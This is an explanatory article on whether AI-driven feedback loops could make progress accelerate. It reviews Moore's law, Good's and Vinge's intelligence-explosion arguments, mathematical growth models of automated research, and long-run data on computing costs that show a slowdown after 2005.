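# Self-accelerating AI progress and the question of a hardware slowdown in the 2010s

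## Shrinking computers, Moore's law and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Self-accelerating progress is technological progress in which each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Computing is the usual candidate, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones, and AI developers now use AI systems to help build their successors. Both are feedback loops, processes whose output returns as an input. Some writers expect AI systems that improve AI to cause an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability. Their forecasts have often relied on steady improvement in computer hardware, which many chip designers think slowed in the 2010s.

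Computing looks as if it is speeding up because computers shrank from room-sized to pocket-sized and the internet spread to most of the world. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, weighed thirty tons and filled a room of 30 by 50 feet, according to Invention & Technology's *ENIAC Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer*. Its 18,000 vacuum tubes performed 5,000 additions a second, according to the American Physical Society (APS). The University of Pennsylvania's *ENIAC-on-a-Chip* describes how students rebuilt the entire machine for its fiftieth anniversary on a silicon chip measuring 7.44 by 5.29 millimetres. The floor of the original room has about 3.5 million times the area of that chip. Science Museum Group's *E.N.I.A.C on a Chip* dates the chip to 1997, so the area halved roughly every two years and four months for half a century. The comparison is crude, since a room also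 holds air and walkways, and 1997 technology could have fit far more on a chip than the students did.

The internet figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. About 15% of people were online in 2005, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), and 76%, or 6.3 billion, were online in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026).

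Neither fact establishes acceleration. A comparison of 1946 and 1997 gives the average pace but doesn't show whether the pace was rising or falling in between. The share of people online cannot exceed 100%, and its percentage growth has already fallen as the share has risen.

### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a very small electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Each generation of chip production technology is called a technology node. Traditionally, each new node halved the area of a transistor by reducing its length and width to about 70% of their previous size. Companies still label nodes with a length, such as 7 nanometres, but the label no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor.

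The best-known forecast about chips began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) observed that a simple chip costs nearly the same to make however many components it carries, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a crowded chip is more likely to be faulty, and past a certain point the waste outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which in 1965 was about 50. Moore, who then ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, found that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. (Sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give 65,536.) His evidence was thin, with a trend line drawn through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

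Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought chips would keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could add only perhaps one more factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this revised version, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

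Moore's law in its current form, a doubling every two years, came from a forecast that growth would slow. At that rate the component count grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled every year.

The historical record is also less regular than the name "law" suggests. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's 1975 arithmetic assumed a chip of some 64,000 components, when the memory chip he cited stored 16,384 bits and soon went out of production. Moore had also quietly switched from describing the chips with the cheapest components to describing the most complex chips on sale. When Tuomi plotted Intel's microprocessors, the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and about every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium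 II families. Counts then jumped, largely because Intel began to put memory on the same chip as the processor. These doubling times are rough fits to irregular data from one company, but they are still a reason not to compare the 2010s with a perfectly steady earlier trend, since there wasn't one.

### Four trends under one name

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost. Popular usage has been much looser. Tuomi recounts that the doubling time became 18 months in the 1980s, a figure Moore denied ever giving. By the early 1990s people were applying the law to the power of microprocessors, and later that decade to the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. One of these claims can be true while another is false, so at least four trends have to be considered separately.

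Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area. It differs from the number of transistors on a chip, since a manufacturer can also make the chip bigger, as Moore's factor of 20 shows. Speed is the number of calculations a processor completes in a second. It depends on the processor's clock, the signal that paces its work, and on how much the processor does in each tick. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088, the processor of an early personal computer, needed 12 ticks on average for one instruction. The energy used per calculation affects how much computing a phone battery can support and how much heat a chip gives off. Price-performance is computing power per dollar, usually measured in operations per second per dollar, and it reflects competition and production volumes as well as engineering.

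For decades the four improved together because a circuit with smaller dimensions could run faster at the same power per unit of area, as Moore noted in 1965. This relationship, later known as Dennard scaling, stopped holding around 2005. Manufacturers kept packing transistors more densely, but they could no longer raise clock speeds as they had before without overheating the chip.

Price can also change independently of density. The price of the 16-kilobit memory chip changed radically over its life while its design capacity stayed the same. The chip was available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests dating it to 1983, seven years later, if one goes by the number shipped. Choosing between first availability and volume can easily create or remove an apparent slowdown in a trend line.

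### Fast, exponential and accelerating growth

Doubling every two years is fast, but an intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares three hypothetical technologies that all start at 1. The linear one gains 10 units every two years, and the exponential one doubles every two years. The super-exponential one grows by 10% in the first two years, 20% in the next two, then 40%, and so on.

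| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 31 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 41 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 51 | 32 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 61 | 64 | 36 |
| 14 | 71 | 128 | 269 |

For ten years the super-exponential technology is the least impressive of the three, but four years later it is far ahead. The test for acceleration is therefore whether a technology's percentage growth rate rises over time, regardless of the level it has reached or how steep its curve looks. Even if Moore's law had held perfectly, it would describe only exponential growth, with a constant percentage growth rate.

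### Good's argument and its gap

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from a British statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the idea in a few sentences, which break down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
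3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

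The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is questionable, since a machine that is better than any human at designing machines may still be unable to improve on its own design. Even if we accept it, the fourth step does not follow, because none of the earlier steps concerns time. A machine that can design a better machine may be no faster at it than its own designers were. Its successor is a better designer but faces a harder problem, since the easier improvements have already been made.

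Whether machines that design better machines produce an intelligence explosion depends on how long each design takes. Suppose every machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, and the first design takes a year. If every later design also takes a year, capability grows by 10% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each design takes 10% longer than the one before, growth is linear, and capability rises each year by a tenth of its starting level. If each design takes about 9% less time than the one before (the previous time divided by 1.1), the entire endless series fits into eleven years and capability goes to infinity on paper, though physical limits would intervene well before that. Only this third case is an explosion, although all three satisfy Good's first three steps and in all three machines keep building better machines without end.

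Which of these is closest to reality is an empirical question, and the history of chip-making hints at both forces, since design tools improved while chips became harder to design. In 1965 Moore speculated that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a working chip without special engineering, which would be a feedback loop of the kind at issue. By 1979, Tuomi reports, Moore was observing that the man-hours needed for new chips were growing exponentially and that design was overtaking manufacture as the main cost.

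In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge added a claim about time that Good had left out. He expected that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would create still more intelligent entities on an ever shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy to human beings, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. The analogy makes one large speed-up plausible, but it does not establish that each later step would be shorter than the last.

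### Why a hardware slowdown might matter

Hardware costs were part of the argument from early on. Good guessed that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million, which was a thousandth of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world by the estimate Good used. On figures like these, the date of the first ultraintelligent machine depends heavily on how quickly components get cheaper. Vinge linked timing to hardware more explicitly. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

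He also described a future in which it never arrives. In that future, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. This comes close to proposing a test, but an imperfect one, because hardware might also level off as transistors approached the size of atoms or factories became too expensive. Neither would be much evidence about whether machines can take over design.

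A hardware slowdown would count against the idea that better computers are enough to make progress accelerate. Chip designers in 2010 had vastly better computers than their predecessors in 1975, so if progress slowed anyway, the help from those computers did not keep up with the growing difficulty of the work. A slowdown would count for less against an intelligence explosion in which AI systems do the design work themselves, because people did most of the thinking throughout this period, and faster computers did not make them think faster.

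In the second, AI software improves itself, and hardware is an input. Researchers need computing power to train AI systems, test new ideas and run any AI systems that assist them. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would require new insight, rather than a hardware problem that Moore's law would solve. If so, a hardware slowdown would not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it could still delay or limit one by making experiments more expensive than they would otherwise be. The effect would depend on whether developers could compensate by buying more chips or finding methods that need less computing to reach the same result.

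## Mathematical models: when a feedback loop speeds itself up

Whether a feedback loop speeds itself up depends on its strength, meaning how much each turn adds to the next, and on how long each turn takes. The first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942, shows how much the length of a turn matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new neutrons, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the count rose this slowly only because about 0.6% of neutrons emerge with a delay and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new neutrons without counting the delayed ones, the loop would have been equally strong, but the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

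The reaction grows exponentially in both versions of the reactor, since each has a constant doubling time. A feedback loop accelerates only if its cycles get shorter or produce larger proportional increases.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the computing power that a dollar buys or the efficiency of AI software. The most common model of its growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

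The left side is how much A grows per unit of time, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p describes how the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. When A doubles, the amount added per unit of time is multiplied by 2^p.

When a technology has become twice as good, it must improve by twice as much per year to keep the same percentage growth. This happens when p = 1, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the yearly improvement less than doubles, so percentage growth falls. If p is above 1, the yearly improvement more than doubles, so percentage growth rises and growth is super-exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In all three cases in the table, the first doubling takes two years.

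| Growth exponent | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 | 150 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 6.6 years |

At p = 1.5, a thousand further doublings would add only about 0.2 years to the 6.6. The doubling times (2 + 1.41 + 1 + 0.71 and so on) sum to about 6.8 years, so in the model A reaches infinity at that point. A also reaches infinity in a finite time for every other exponent above 1.

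The row for p = 0.5 is easy to misread. A grows roughly with the square of time, so it gains more each year than the year before, and its curve bends upwards. Better tools do produce larger improvements, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

An exponent slightly above 1 is also hard to distinguish from 1 itself. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that an exponent of 2 leads to infinity after one unit of time, 1.1 after ten units and 1.01 after a hundred. For a technology that starts out doubling every two years, a unit is a little under three years. An exponent of 1.01 therefore puts infinity almost three centuries away, and for most of that time the curve would look like an ordinary exponential.

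### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation gives no reason for p to have one value or another. Recent models of AI research derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easier ones run out.

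With a constant number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Progress can stay exponential only if the workforce keeps growing. When research labour grows by a steady percentage each year, the technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that percentage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, call this ratio r, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. (Ord uses r for the growth exponent instead.) Effort here accumulates over time, so 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people.

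Now let AI systems do all the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work one unit of computing power performs, then a stock of computing power C supplies research labour L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1.

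Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4. While a fixed number of people do the research, p is 0.6 and progress slows. Once AI systems do it, p is 1.4 and progress accelerates. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.8, handing the research to AI systems raises p from 0.2 to 0.6. Progress gets an initial boost but then continues to slow.

The ratio r determines whether a fully automated loop accelerates, but not how sharply. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 give r = 2, and so do 0.2 and 0.1. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings, including that one, takes about eight years with the first pair of values and about thirty with the second.

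Jones's equation also shows how much a hardware slowdown would affect a software loop. If r is below 1 but computing power keeps growing for reasons outside the loop, software efficiency eventually grows at r/(1−r) times the rate of computing power. With r = 0.5 the two grow at the same rate, and with r = 0.8 software grows four times as fast. Halving the growth rate of hardware therefore eventually halves that of software. If r is above 1, software can accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips, though hardware growth affects when software progress becomes fast.

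Yudkowsky offered a shortcut for deciding which case is real. Human engineers improved chips exponentially even though their brains did not get faster. If the difficulty of designing chips had risen steeply enough to prevent an explosion, he argued, those engineers should have managed less than exponential improvement. In Jones's terms, this works if research effort was constant, because exponential growth from constant effort requires β to be 0, and any λ above 0 then gives an accelerating loop. But Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in successive chips. Exponential improvement from exponentially growing effort is compatible with any value of r, so the argument depends on whether chips improved faster than effort grew. He thought they had, and later estimates of the returns to research mostly support this for hardware, though they vary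 widely for software.

### When several loops run together

The assumption L = CA is extreme because it leaves people out and treats more efficient AI as simply more workers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace it with a more general test. They draw AI development as a diagram with an arrow from each input to each output it helps produce. Each arrow is labelled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input.

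Cunningham and colleagues' baseline diagram contains two loops that start and end at the efficiency of AI software, or algorithms. One is direct, because existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of the two strengths. If the total exceeds 1, the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, even with people and computing power held fixed. The researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time.

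To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%. The second loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI systems become more useful to researchers, so that a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.7% instead, the total rises to 1.06 and progress accelerates. The shift need not be abrupt, because the growth rate changes only slowly when the total is just below or just above 1.

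Cunningham and colleagues also write their condition in terms of r. Acceleration requires that the product of three terms exceed 1: r, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In the fully automated model, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1. When people still do most of the work, research effort responds only weakly to better AI, so r has to be much larger. If a 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by only 0.2%, r must exceed 5. This is probably the simplest explanation of how better computers could help with chip design for decades without accelerating chip progress. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts AI research in 2026 below the threshold as well, though moving towards it.

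Money adds further loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. This can happen across a whole economy or inside one company, and in principle such a loop could accelerate even without better algorithms. Because several things now accumulate at once, including algorithms, data and chips for different uses, adding up the loops through algorithms is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a matrix that records how strongly each of these stocks speeds up the growth of every other one. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, replaces the sum, and the threshold is again 1.

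The same reasoning applies to laboratories that learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. Here the number is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold of 1 even when each laboratory alone is below it. For example, if three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each receives another 0.15 from each of the other two, together they reach 1.1. Measurements inside a single laboratory could therefore miss an acceleration in the field.

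### How long each turn takes

The models so far treat progress as continuous, so they do not include the length of each turn of the feedback loop. An older line of work started from that length. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, considered what would happen if AI systems took over the work behind falling computing costs. In Ord's retelling of the simplest version, human researchers double the speed of computers in two years. AI researchers who run on those computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky did the same calculation with a first doubling of 18 months, which gives infinite speed after 36 months, and warned against taking it as a quantitative estimate.

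This simple version sets λ to 1 and β to 0 in Jones's equation, which means that doubling research labour doubles progress and chips never get harder to improve. These are about the most favourable assumptions available, and they give a growth exponent of 2.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presented a more careful model but kept both assumptions. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and added a yearly budget for buying AI systems that do research. Time is counted from the start of this spending, when the research community is still its ordinary human size. If a year's spending at starting prices buys as much research capacity as the human field has, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred therefore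 makes the wait less than five times longer, because falling costs soon matter more than the amount spent.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid. He instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He identified the continued fall in costs as the weakest assumption. Costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had arrived in time, and he had only faith, based on past performance, that undiscovered ones would do the same.

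In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec then asked how much of this depended on exponential improvement. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but reaches infinity in finite time if computers add the knowledge. He next weakened the link between knowledge and speed. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, it again reaches infinity in finite time, which surprised him.

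The reason is easier to see with separate generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. A thousand generations take about 15 years and a million about 29, and only finitely many are completed before any given date. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the times are 2 years, 6 months, under 3 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

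### Acceleration without infinity

Between exponential growth and growth to infinity lies a kind of growth that the equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot represent. Its standard example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential, but A remains finite on every date. The logarithm of A, roughly its number of digits, grows exponentially. A technology that went from 10 to 100 in one year would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the year after that. The doubling times shrink in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, like the design times of Moravec's slower machines.

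Ord reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil thought that long-run data already showed such growth, and found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The equation would apply if A counted AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. This is a narrow case among the continuous models. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth reach infinity in finite time, and any duplication of work or rising difficulty could easily push growth below exponential.

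Ord's main result is that the case stops being narrow once the model includes the time each turn of the loop takes. Real loops move in steps, because a developer has to finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one turn the generation time. For example, under the rule dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, A reaches infinity after one year in continuous time. If the rule is instead applied once a year, adding A² to A each time, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This growth is still extraordinarily fast, but A is only 2 after the first year, when the continuous model reaches infinity.

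No rule, however steep, can give infinity with a fixed generation time, because only finitely many turns fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all those turns add up without limit.

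Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly failing the other. For example, if the nth turn takes 1/n of a year, A stays finite on every date, even if each turn multiplies it by 2^A. Shortening the nth turn to 1/n^1.01 of a year is enough for A to reach infinity by a finite date, even if that turn adds only 1/n to A.

Shrinking doubling times are therefore not evidence that growth will reach infinity. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time falls towards zero while each step takes a year. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. The usual growth equation would imply that this measure was on its way to infinity, but it would never get there if the pattern simply continued.

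Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The theorem matters in practice because of what happens when generation times stop shrinking. If each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, growth accelerates only while generations are getting shorter, then becomes exponential again at a faster rate. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through a similar period of acceleration, then fast exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

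Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different model. An extra gain in capability can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much money and effort go into research. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, such a gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, so a loop just above the threshold could go unnoticed for some time.

Slower kinds of growth could still be harmful. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would arrive every year, even if research never sped up again.

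### Software, chip technology and chip production

How long each turn of the loop takes depends on what the AI systems are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the same three authors who defined r, distinguishes three loops. The last column of the table gives its estimates of how much each loop could still raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits. The authors call these figures very rough.

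| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delays | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies on training methods, data and other non-hardware improvements | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies that develop chips and chip-making equipment | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to print the chips | About a millionfold |
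| Chip production | With robots, all the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues think the slower loops are more likely to accelerate on their own. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance at about 50% for software, the fastest loop, 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production, the slowest. Chip production has the highest figure because robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, double their output when their number doubles, and any improvement in their design increases output further.

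Because of these delays, the continuous equation soon stops being a reasonable guide. In the earlier case of p = 1.5 with a first doubling of two years, the seventh doubling takes three months, which is as long as training one new model. From then on, every training run has to deliver more than a doubling to keep growth on the curve. Quicker improvements that leave the model unchanged, such as better prompts or surrounding software, could help for a while, but Ord expects these to run out soon unless the model improves as well. In chip production, where a factory takes years to build, even the first doubling would be shorter than one turn of the loop.

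Forethought replies that the delays could shrink, since AI systems might find ways to train models and build factories faster. As evidence that rapid physical production is possible, it points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore the number of fly brains, within days, though it concedes that a fly's brain is much less flexible than a computer chip. The example shows that physics allows something that computes to double in days, but it does not show that a chip factory could come close to that speed.

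Loops can also work together. Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values and check whether the sum exceeds 1. With values of 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, neither loop would accelerate alone, but the two together would. The sum does not account for timing, however. Software progress would slow between deliveries of better chips, and the chip makers' timetable would limit the combined acceleration. A hardware slowdown would weaken an intelligence explosion most when the loops can accelerate only together, since it might bring the sum below 1.

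Forethought describes several ways the three loops might unfold. In one, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and acceleration resumes only once AI has also taken over chip design or manufacture. In another, acceleration begins only once all three loops are running, and it starts from about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s.

### Where the models may fail

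These conclusions all depend on numbers that the equations hold constant but that probably change in reality. Human population growth shows the risk of assuming they stay constant. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Someone who fitted a growth equation to the first four doublings would have found an exponent above 1 and predicted an infinite population within decades, but growth slowed instead. Davidson and colleagues accept that r eventually falls below 1 in any technology, so acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve.

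Ord draws the stronger conclusion that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude growth to infinity, because that depends on the entire future relationship between A and its speed of growth. An exponent above 1 today is only limited evidence for continued acceleration. The models' sensitivity near the threshold adds to the problem, because current measures of AI progress cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.95 from one of 1.05.

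A loop may also accelerate briefly and then stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which two processes use compute and AI improves only one. If each uses half of the compute, cutting the improved process's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some parts of the system also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

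A shortage of inputs can have the same effect. Research needs experiments, data and, for now, human judgement as well as AI labour. A million AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. In the equations, research then responds less strongly to better AI. How much the supply of computing power limits AI research is still disputed.

The equations may underestimate how much adding AI researchers would speed up progress. Jones's λ is at most 1 because human researchers duplicate work and communicate slowly. In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, since all its parts could exchange ideas in full detail. If he was right, λ could exceed 1, and a loop could accelerate even if the difficulty of finding ideas rose quite quickly. There is not yet much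 evidence on whether very large groups of AI researchers would be this productive.

Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithmic improvements stop adding to capability once they outrun the computing power available for training. In their example, a developer with 10 units of training compute could never exceed a capability of 100, however good its algorithms became. Software efficiency could then accelerate without making AI systems more capable, because hardware would limit them. They cite research finding that past algorithmic progress has favoured large-scale training. But developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, in which case a chip shortage would lead them to look for other methods.

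Physical limits are the most certain obstacle and the hardest to locate. Burtsev's simulations include a fixed ceiling, which makes research harder as AI approaches it. In his fastest scenario, AI takes less than half a year to move between two markers of capability that would be 72 years apart without feedback, and then the reproduction number falls towards zero. In his slowest, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI still covers the same gap in 53 years. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to forecast dates. The simulations show that even a brief acceleration can have large effects, and that a feedback loop that never speeds itself up can still bring events forward by nearly two decades.

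In the models that derive p from Jones's equation, A measures efficiency, so a higher A means that the same AI work takes less computing power. Ord objects that this describes an explosion of cheap labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The lower bound holds only if extra efficiency can substitute for better thinking. A billion copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that the next step requires. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, which might not accelerate even if the narrow ones did.

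Replacing efficiency with a measure of intelligence would create a different problem, because such measures have no natural scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of those odds. Both descriptions are correct, so whether a percentage growth rate is rising, the test for acceleration, can depend on the choice of scale. Computing power per dollar, transistor density and the computing needed for a fixed task avoid this problem because doubling any of them has a definite meaning.

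## Long-run records of computing, internet growth and productivity

### The cost of a computation

Records of computing power per dollar go back to the nineteenth century, when clerks did most calculations by hand. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. He measured computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he used addition speed for the early devices, a formula that also accounts for memory for devices from the 1940s to early 1970s, and benchmarks (standard sets of computing tasks) for later ones.

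Joining different tests end to end could easily introduce errors. As a check, a colleague of his timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine had 470 billion times the power of a person by that direct test, and 410 billion times by the index built from the joined tests. The two figures are close, though the direct test covered only simple arithmetic.

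Nordhaus split the years after 1945 into periods of about a decade and fitted a constant rate of cost decline to each. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, applied the same method to processors sold between 2000 and 2022. The table gives both sets of rates as ordinary percentages, converted from logarithmic rates. The two series overlap but are not strictly comparable, because processor prices and whole-computer prices can move differently.

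| Period | What the series prices | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | Whole machines | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | Whole machines | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Whole machines | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Whole machines | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Whole machines | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Whole machines | 52% | 0.9 years |
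| 1995–2006 | Whole machines | 46% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | Processors | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | Processors | 19% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | Processors | 3% | 21 years |

Progress in computing accelerated sharply twice, around 1945 and around 1985. It slowed between those dates, but Nordhaus could not establish exactly when or why. Costs fell only about half as fast around 1980 as around 1950, which fits poorly with the idea that better computers steadily speed up the design of their successors. The sudden acceleration around 1985 does not look much like a smooth feedback loop either.

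The 21-year figure for 2015–2022 probably exaggerates the later slowdown. It averages four benchmarks. On the one that times single tasks involving decimal numbers, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of processors that do well on it. On the most favourable benchmark, which counts how many whole-number tasks a processor completes in a given time, the cost halved every 5.9 years, which is still slower than in any of Nordhaus's post-war periods.

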